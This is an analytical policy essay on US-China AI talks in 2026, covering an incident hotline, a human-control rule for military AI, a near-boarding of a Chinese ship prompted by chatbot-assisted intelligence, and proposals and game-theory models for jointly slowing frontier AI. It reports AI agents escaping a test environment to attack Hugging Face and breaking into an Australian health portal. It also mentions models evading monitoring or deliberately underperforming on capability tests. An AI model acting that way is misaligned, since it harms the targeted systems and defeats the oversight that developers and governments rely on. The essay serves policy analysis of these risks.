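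On September 20, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Bessent told reporters that the two countries had established the dialogue. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's commerce ministry soon confirmed that the dialogue had taken place (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

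Beijing was slower to endorse the channel. When reporters asked about it, the Foreign Ministry referred them to the responsible department, according to Huxiu. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also played it down, saying the hotline was still a concept. But by the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on September 25, both governments had accepted it. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

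| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
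| Incident channel | "agreed to establish" it | "agree to establish" it |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two texts are close enough that the governments probably negotiated them together. They differ mainly in what they call AI. Trump had recently begun calling it "super intelligence," and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text does not use it, and Huxiu reports that the Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording. The name matters little, but the White House claimed slightly more agreement than the Chinese text shows.

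The Chinese list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible." The memorandum would be separate from the AI channel and may be more useful in a military emergency.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said their meeting would advance the AI dialogue. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology." On November 20, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on military AI, in remarks published by AsiaOne.

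Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Xi often uses this phrase. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, quotes it from Xi's July speech at an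 AI conference in Shanghai, and Xi used nearly the same words beside Trump in Washington in September. The phrase is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, because it refers to AI in general and sets no specific rule for armed forces.

Bessent led the American side of the AI talks and had just returned from Shenzhen, so he was well placed to know what the presidents had said, but he also wanted to present the trip as a success. Most likely, Trump and Xi both spoke in favor of human control over military AI, and Bessent made their exchange sound more precise than it was. Without an agreed text, neither government can hold the other to specific wording, which is what the American commander in the Mediterranean tried to do with the naval rules in 1973.

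### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

Officials have met at least once under the dialogue. Both September texts call the November meeting the "next exchange," so both governments apparently count the New York session as the first. It is less clear whether officials held the second session as planned. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but their conversation could not replace a meeting where specialists compare how they test models. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions no such meeting, and by early December there was no clear public record of one.

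The channel does not seem to be operating yet. In September, both governments promised only to establish it, and on November 10 Bessent was still describing it as something they had agreed to set up. By early December there was no public sign of named contacts, a test call or any use of the line.

Neither September text commits either government to respond when the other uses the channel, and China's record makes this a serious gap. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China also canceled the naval safety talks in 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University researcher interviewed by Lim and Kok, wants designated contacts, emergency procedures and a classification of incidents. He thinks such a mechanism would require both sides to accept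 that they share some vulnerabilities, but would not require strategic trust.

Companies would also have to take part, because they are often the first to know that a model has done something dangerous. Xiao, who also works at Tsinghua, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who understand the most advanced models mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to handle an international crisis. Xiao suggests starting with emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

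In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If they had attacked a Chinese bank instead, investigators in Beijing might have traced the intrusion to an American company and suspected the American government. US officials could have quickly called Beijing to explain that a test had gone wrong, but only if OpenAI had promptly told them. In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of this until September, a delay that would make a warning useless in a crisis.

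Economic officials are also a doubtful choice to run the channel. Bessent and He are in charge of trade and finance, and Huxiu notes that the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations. They could probably handle an accident that affected banks or companies, but a direct line between the two militaries would be much faster if American troops were about to board a Chinese ship.

### The Chinese cargo ship

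Something close to that happened in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The report "immediately set off alarm bells," according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen 2026), the CNN article that disclosed the episode in September. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship.

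The report was wrong. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). In Huxiu's retelling, aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and concluded that it was baseless. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes one of CNN's sources as saying that it had "almost started a war."

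That last judgment is speculative, since China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, so some details could also be wrong. But even a brief search of a Chinese ship on false grounds would have been a serious incident between two nuclear powers.

Huxiu presents the near-boarding as the direct cause of the incident channel, because CNN published its story two days before the New York talks. The timing is weak evidence, since Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an AI dialogue in May and the US military had known about the error since the spring. Huxiu acknowledges that neither government has linked the near-boarding to the channel.

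The channel would probably not have stopped the operation. Officials can report an AI incident only if they know one has occurred, and the commanders preparing to board thought they had found a smuggler. They also had a reason not to call Beijing, because a warning could have let the crew turn back or throw the cargo overboard.

A working channel would have been more useful after a boarding. Once the search found nothing, Washington could have admitted the mistake within hours, before Chinese leaders decided how to respond. Those leaders would have had to take much of the explanation on trust, because Washington would not have wanted to reveal its intelligence, but a prompt admission would have been easier to believe than one that followed a week of denials.

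It is also unclear whether the averted boarding would have counted as an incident. The Americans called off the operation before they reached the ship, and a Chinese spokesperson later claimed to know nothing about it. Reporting it would have embarrassed the United States and revealed how its analysts use chatbots. A government is unlikely to volunteer such information unless it is clearly obliged to. The US and Soviet navies had an easier task when they discussed near misses, because both crews had usually seen them.

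The human-control rule would have changed even less. A human analyst consulted the chatbot, human officers planned the boarding, and human troops would have carried it out, so the operation would have satisfied every version of the rule that Bessent described. A person caught the error, but only by questioning the report itself. To reliably prevent the mistake, a rule would have had to require someone to check AI-assisted intelligence against the original sources before commanders acted on it.

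### What the human-control rule forbids

Bessent's three descriptions of the Shenzhen agreement would have different effects. If humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes, a drone would not be allowed to select its own targets. If the ban on autonomy covers only major military actions, the drone might be allowed to carry out a small strike on its own. If a human only has to be involved in launching a major operation, a general could order an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved."

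The presidents probably didn't mean the strictest version. Some warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would react too slowly, and neither navy is likely to give them up. The loosest version forbids something neither government is known to want. Political leaders have their own reasons to keep decisions about war in human hands, and Xi in particular has spent years tightening his control over the Chinese military.

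A rival could rarely observe a breach of any version. Satellites can detect a missile launch but not whether an officer approved it. The same drone can operate with or without a human approval step, and a software update could remove it overnight. Even an inspector who saw the approval step in peacetime would not know whether commanders would keep it in a war. A spy might find out, and a response too fast for a person would look suspicious. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking had a similar weakness, because outsiders could seldom prove the purpose of a theft.

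Reciprocity therefore cannot do much to sustain the rule, since a government cannot respond to a violation it is unable to detect. The rule has to depend mostly on self-interest. A state has a strong reason not to let its own machines start a nuclear war by mistake, whatever its rival does. That reason is weaker for drones and cyberattacks, where speed can decide a fight and a single error is less likely to be catastrophic. The Lima promise is more limited than the one Bessent described, but probably safer.

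According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun wants China and the United States to strengthen the Lima promise by agreeing on red lines and detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic. Sun would also extend the promise to Britain, France and Russia. Russia's agreement would add the most, since Britain and France already made their broader promise in 2022.

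### When a person approves machine advice in seconds

Militaries also use AI to recommend targets to human operators. A speaker in PBS's *The hidden dangers of AI in modern warfare* distinguishes these decision support systems from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human oversight. The operator approves the recommendations, often through an interface that resembles a chatbot or a game, but the speaker doubts how much oversight this provides.

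Suppose a system recommends 120 targets an hour and six of them are mistakes. An officer who reviews them all has 30 seconds for each. If the officer sees only the system's own summary, the mistakes will look much like the correct recommendations, and most will probably get through. Allowing a minute for each summary would not help much. The officer needs independent evidence, such as the original photograph or intercepted message, and enough time to examine it. That would mean approving fewer targets an hour, which a commander may not accept during a battle.

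A hurried approval would satisfy the rule, since it still counts as human involvement. The Lima promise has the same problem on a larger scale. A president warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond and little chance to examine how the systems produced the warning.

A stricter standard would require that the person approving an attack have access to the underlying evidence and a minimum time to consider it, except when defending against incoming weapons. The two governments could exchange their rules as a confidence-building measure. Neither could verify the other's compliance, but each would learn what the other expects of its officers, and the officers would have a written rule to cite if a superior told them to skip the review.

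### Who decides what counts as an incident

The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Some threshold is necessary because minor AI failures are common. By August 9, 2026, the British research center CLTR had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems acting outside human control, most of which caused no real damage, according to Huxiu.

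According to Huxiu's summary of American media reports, the channel would cover AI incidents that could seriously threaten national security, such as AI sabotage, attacks on critical facilities, dangers involving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and technology leaks. Including leaks could be contentious, because Washington could then use the channel to complain about Chinese companies' distillation of American models.

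China wants an equal say in such matters. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi says reciprocity means that "neither side stands above the other" and that both sides' concerns are treated equally. Wang was describing the whole relationship, but Chinese experts apply the principle to AI. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual reporting of safety incidents but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Huxiu's commentator warns that if one side writes the definition, it could use the line to put pressure on the other whenever it likes.

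The concern is reasonable, but Beijing has done little to address it. Xiao writes that China has yet to publish a clear agenda for the dialogue, so the United States has proposed many of the topics. China could also bring its own complaints to the channel. For instance, Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. If both governments used the channel for disputes like these, officials might stop treating its messages as urgent.

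The two governments could avoid part of the problem by separating the right to call from the duty to report. Either government should be free to call whenever it is worried, whether or not the other agrees that an incident has occurred. Only a duty to report needs a shared definition of an incident. That definition could begin with a short list of cases that both sides would want to hear about, such as one country's AI system attacking the other's hospitals or power grid without orders. Xiao proposes that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure, which could supply much of the list.

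### Is the human-control rule separate from competition?

When Bessent announced the Shenzhen agreement, he said that a rule against launching major operations without human involvement had "nothing to do with competition." In the same interview, reported by AsiaOne, he argued that American companies needed to keep their technological lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. The administration also kept chip export controls off the agenda in New York, according to Huxiu.

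The White House is equally firm that the dialogue must not lead to international regulation. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control." On the morning of the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Justice Department).

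This public stance is compatible with Bessent's private diplomacy, although there is some tension between them and Roytburg sees a mismatch. Washington can support a line between two governments while rejecting global governance, because the line creates no international authority. But with only a bilateral line, no neutral body would investigate a disputed incident, and other countries could suffer from an AI accident without receiving a warning. The day before the summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the UN Security Council to work toward a global alert system. Cai wants developing countries included in AI governance.

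Bessent's claim about competition is mostly right for now, because the rule limits no chips or models and forbids little that either military seems to want. It will remain right only as long as human involvement is not much of a disadvantage on the battlefield. If air defenses run entirely by AI began to outperform those that wait for a person's approval, the rule would stop both militaries from using their best weapons. The country with the better AI, at present probably the United States, would lose more. Each government would then have a reason to drop the approval step quietly, or to suspect that the other already had.

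## Proposals to slow frontier AI jointly

Keeping a human involved in military decisions requires neither country to give up much capability, at least for now. A joint slowdown would require both to give up some, because its purpose is to delay more powerful models. It would be formal arms control if the countries signed a treaty, and an informal cap if they made matching promises.

When a Soviet captain broke the 1972 naval rules, the Americans usually saw it at once and lost little. If a Chinese or American laboratory secretly kept improving its models during a slowdown, the other country might not find out until a much stronger model appeared. The cheater would keep the lead it had gained and could use the new model to build the next one faster. A slowdown therefore needs either good verification or a very strong expectation that the other side will reciprocate. On September 8, 2026, Bessent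 said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Less than two weeks later he opened the AI dialogue with China, which has so far produced no limit on development.

### The main proposals of 2026

Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known proposal that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was doing more of the work of building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

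Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access its employees have, so they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to require it of them. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Training would continue throughout. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend.

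In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) described the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls." These aims conflict. China would be promising to slow down while the United States kept restricting the chips China needs to catch up, and Beijing could easily see this as an attempt to lock in the American lead. Some Americans are suspicious too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. A leader does give up less than its competitors when everyone slows down, but Anthropic committed itself to the first step whether or not its competitors followed.

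The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two governments to start discussing a slowdown at their September talks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of the security threats that would justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
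- a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on aligning and controlling AI
- a statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control

None of these proposals would slow AI development by itself. The second borrowed from a post in which CCTV, China's state broadcaster, called for separating genuine security threats from "merely technological competition." The report argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to take part. The Communist Party probably thinks it can manage its own laboratories and worries more about an American company rushing out a model that nobody can control. The American and Chinese governments agreed that month on an incident channel and another meeting, but they promised only to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits.

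The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a year or two would not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States cannot get enough time by acting alone. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then push hard for an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group's fallback, Plan B, is for the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing and to try to slow China down.

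*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes one version of the deal, the group's Plan A. Under the plan, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power and opens its research to the other, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and companies train models only in audited clusters.

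### What could a slowdown limit?

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, looks like the easiest thing to limit because it requires chips, which inspectors can count. Governments might, for example, ban training runs above 10^26 operations, which about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform in three months at 40 percent of their rated speed. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that. A lower ceiling would catch more models, but inspectors would have to cover many more companies and data centers, and governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling as algorithms improved.

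The disclosure creates a particular difficulty for Plan A. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says publishing better algorithms was supposed to be safe under the plan because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publication could help a cheater. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the disclosure covers most of the models but not all, so Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. A cluster of 30,000 advanced chips is also still a large installation with a large electricity supply. Compute limits have lost much of their safety margin, but they could still constrain the most expensive models.

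OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, in November. It measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Loss has an advantage over most tests because a company can forecast it before training and so know in advance whether a model would cross a limit.

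Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. The table shows figures for OpenAI's models from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The last column is a general index of capability.

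| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. oaoage also warns that a company can shift its loss figure by changing how it arranges the training or formats the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The figures also come from each company's own software, so only the trends are comparable between companies. Before adopting such a limit, two rival governments would have to agree on a common test and on who runs it.

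Anthropic would rather combine several measures: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, and a company would find it harder to manipulate all of them. But a company can measure a model's capability only after training it, and could make the model underperform on the tests to get a low score. A combination also gives two suspicious governments more to argue about when one measure crosses its limit and another does not.

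Secrecy makes such measures hard to use between rivals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. Anthropic had invited these evaluators, and it would probably not show a Chinese inspector more.

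The AI Futures Project prefers to limit how companies use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every computing job, classify it as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, while the share serving customers rises to 51 percent, so the company can keep earning money from its chips during the slowdown. Publishing such figures is practical, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute.

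Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. A limit set as a fixed share of compute also allows more computation as companies buy more chips. If compute doubles every six months, 20 percent of a company's compute in about ten months will equal 66 percent of what it has today.

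Amodei's November essay suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. According to modeling that Lifland describes, this would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, which rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's own experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up.

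Public release is the easiest stage for a rival to observe, and governments can already restrict it. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. But a company can use a model in its own research without releasing it, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an internal test. A limit on release would not restrict the process that worries Amodei most.

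### How compute growth shortens a pause

Suppose that the two countries solved the measurement problem and both stopped improving their models. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long such a pause could last before cheating became too tempting. The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower improves in two ways:

$$\text{follower's progress} = \text{own research} + \delta \times \text{(gap behind the leader)}$$

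The second term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge to the follower. In the example, δ is about 0.11, so diffusion alone closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month. It provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes. So if the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

The leader also has those 12 months to discover that the follower is cheating and restart its own development. While both sides observe a pause, the gap between them stays the same, but companies keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. After two years, each country would have 16 times as much compute and could do research four times as fast. A follower that began cheating then would catch up in 5.74 months.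 This is more than a quarter of the original 12 months because diffusion does not speed up with compute.

With less time to respond, the leader has to watch more closely to deter cheating. A country will accept the pause only while it gains more from cooperating than the monitoring costs. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in less than 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the first day.

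These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the values that each country places on winning, cooperating and avoiding catastrophe. The scenario behind the model also assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe under unrestrained development. A government that thought the danger much smaller would gain less from a pause and pay for less monitoring. The example fixes the time for responding to a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If that time shrank as well, the agreement would fail sooner. Even when cooperation would work, racing remains an equilibrium, meaning neither country would gain by stopping alone.

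The mechanism is more convincing than the proposed timelines. Amodei's extra year or two roughly fits within the limit in the example, but Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than the limit even with cheap monitoring. The two countries could make it take longer for a cheater to catch up by also limiting the number of new chips, though this would hurt every business that uses AI and would not stop algorithms from improving. If researchers kept finding ways to train the same model with less compute, a cheater would catch up faster even with the same chips.

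### Can AI be counted and capped?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against any such agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons, because one model can do legal work, write phishing messages and help design proteins on the same day, with nothing for an inspector to see. Countries compete with chips, electricity, trained models and engineers, none of which they consider suitable for inspections or ceilings. They add that American companies would obey an agreement because US courts enforce the law, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not.

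A compute limit would not require inspectors to sort models into military and civilian ones, which Dodge and Hochberg rightly say is impossible. It restricts how much computing power a country uses to build stronger models, whatever their purpose, and inspectors can count chips. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on hardware, rented computing and chips already in circulation, which governments could not enforce without tracking the same things. Their evidence that China gets around the current controls, such as a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing Nvidia chips, therefore counts against export controls as well as a compute limit.

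Their objection is stronger against limits on how companies use the chips. A data center looks much the same from outside whether it is running a model for customers or training a new one. To tell the difference, auditors need the company's logs, which are only as reliable as the people and software that produce them. Auditors can therefore count AI chips well enough to verify a ceiling on hardware, but they need much more intrusive access to verify a ceiling on research.

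### Does a slowdown help whoever is behind?

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China wants arms control for AI because it is behind. If everyone agrees to slow down but China speeds up, China gains. The gap is small enough for this to matter. Anthropic, which wants democracies to stay ahead, says they have a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model quality. A follower can also learn from models the leader has already released, for example through distillation, so it keeps improving even if the leader stops.

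The objection is correct about a unilateral pause, which in Gan's example erases the leader's whole lead within a year. A pause that both countries observe preserves the lead, which gives China a reason to refuse it. China might still accept if it feared an American accident more than staying behind, as the Center for American Progress suggests, or if the United States offered it something in return.

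China could still spend the pause building its own chip industry. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A long pause could thus preserve the American lead in models while eroding the lead in compute that makes a breakout slow. This is the best argument for Amodei's insistence on export controls, but those controls also make the deal less attractive to China, which has to accept it.

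### Should the talks aim for less?

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) argues that the official talks should be an exchange of information rather than a negotiation. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly to explain how they test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and how they reduce those risks. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful, without waiting for the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action.

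This approach avoids most of the problems described above. Because neither country concedes anything, neither needs to verify that it got something in return. The experts could also work without settling export controls or China's preference for publishing its models, either of which could stall the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the trouble at the 2024 Geneva meeting partly to a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, who turned the discussion to politics and trade. They say the two sides might eventually discuss red lines and limits on releasing models, but only after a gradual process has restored some trust.

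Parallel action works when each country would want the measure even if the other refused it. Its proponents cite Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which fits because neither president wanted a machine to make that decision. Slowing AI development is different because each government thinks it would lose a lot by doing so alone. Gradual confidence-building would also take too long if Amodei is right that a much more dangerous swarm could be 6 to 12 months away.

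Still, a technical exchange may have to come first. Governments cannot agree on a limit to a model's capability until they can measure it the same way, and Chinese and American testers have little experience of working together. But ruling out any further aim at the start would be a mistake, because officials who know they may one day need a common standard would choose different tests to compare than officials who only want to swap advice.

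### What the two governments could do without a treaty

Safety research is the best candidate for sharing. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States could benefit from publishing its work on alignment and control even if China published nothing. Chinese developers could build the methods into models that people download worldwide, which would make an accident less likely. In the example from Gan's model, the pause also lasts longer, 25.5 months instead of 18.9, if both countries commit to matching safety research and can verify it, because cooperating becomes more valuable and cheating becomes less valuable.

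Much safety research is difficult to share because it also makes AI more useful. A method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably improves both commercial and military products. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Detailed accounts of how a company monitors its agents could also help someone evade the monitoring. The two governments could start by sharing ways to detect deception or test whether a model obeys a shutdown order, and leave out details of the systems that guard particular companies.

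Officials could share testing methods on similar terms. Test questions about biological weapons may contain dangerous information, so they would do better to compare procedures and exchange results rather than share the questions. They should also keep some tests private, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them.

Governments could give each other advance notice of large training runs, as nuclear powers do for missile launches. Radar and satellites can confirm a launch, but a government that didn't disclose a training run might never be caught. A threshold of 10^26 operations would also miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. It might be better to require notice when a company starts using a much stronger model in its own AI research, since that could speed up all later development. Companies would first have to tell their own governments. Even without verification,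 such notices would give officials some background if the other country later called to report a runaway model.

Short waiting periods are also possible without a treaty, because each government can impose one on its own companies. If the United States adopted a 14-day wait and China did not, Lifland's figures suggest that American companies would lose two to four weeks, which a country about six months ahead could tolerate. A 60- to 90-day wait could set them back two to five months and use up much of that lead. The governments could begin with 14 days and lengthen the wait only as each gained confidence in the other.

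Informal promises could not secure a pause of several years or a shared ceiling on research compute. Both would require inspectors with access to data centers and company logs, and laws obliging companies to let them in. The evaluators now working inside American companies could develop the inspection methods. But China has no reason to trust their results, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how little of the evidence Beijing could check.

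## Why some understandings held and others failed

Nobody has tried a joint slowdown of AI, so the best evidence on whether one could last comes from limits rivals have tried on other technologies. The table compares the proposed slowdown with seven earlier cases. "Untested" means that no limit exists yet, or that neither side has had a strong reason to break it.

| Case | What it limits | What holds it in place | How a rival would see a breach | How long it has lasted | What ended or strained it |
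|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for warships and aircraft | Dangerous maneuvers | Reciprocity, regular meetings and, between Washington and Moscow, a binding agreement | Crews see it at once | US-Soviet rules since 1972; detailed US-China rules since 2014 | Disputed waters; China canceled talks in 2022 |
| Nuclear test moratoria | Nuclear explosions | Reciprocity | Seismic and other sensors detect all but very small tests | 1958–1961; again since 1996 among the five recognized nuclear powers | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961; Washington accused China of a small test in 2026 |
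| Warhead limits without a binding treaty | Launchers and bombers, later also warheads | Matching public promises; since February 2026, only Russia's | Satellites see silos and submarines but not the warheads inside missiles | SALT II, 1979–1986; New START limits, 2023–2026 | The United States passed a SALT II ceiling in 1986; New START expired |
| Anti-satellite pledge | Missile tests that destroy satellites | Public promises and fear of debris | Radars track the debris | Since 2022; largely untested | Weapons in orbit fall outside it |
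| Agreement on commercial hacking | Government theft of trade secrets to help companies | The threat of US sanctions | Investigators may trace it years later | From 2015; Washington alleged breaches by 2018 | Hidden breaches and the trade conflict |
| Truce over chips and rare earths | Some export controls and tariffs | Fear of retaliation | Governments publish new controls but can quietly delay licenses | Since October 2025; untested beyond its first year | New restrictions that the published terms did not forbid |
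| US-China understandings on AI | Machine control of nuclear use and, by Bessent's account, of major military operations | Mostly self-interest | A rival would rarely see it | Since 2024; untested | No agreed text for the wider military rule |
| Joint slowdown of frontier AI | The pace of AI development | Nothing yet | Inspectors could count chips but not easily tell what they were doing | Untested proposal | Does not apply |

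Most of the limits that failed ended openly. The Soviet Union announced in 1961 that it would resume testing, Reagan announced in 1986 that the SALT ceilings would no longer guide American decisions, and New START expired on a date that both governments had known for five years. Only the hacking agreement eroded mainly through breaches that one side tried to hide. Any explanation therefore has to cover why governments leave a limit openly as well as why they cheat.

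### Restraint as a repeated game

The political scientist Fearon writes that the usual model of arms control is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each country does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both break it than if both keep it. Countries that face this choice only once will both break the limit. If they face it every year, each also has to consider how the other will respond later.

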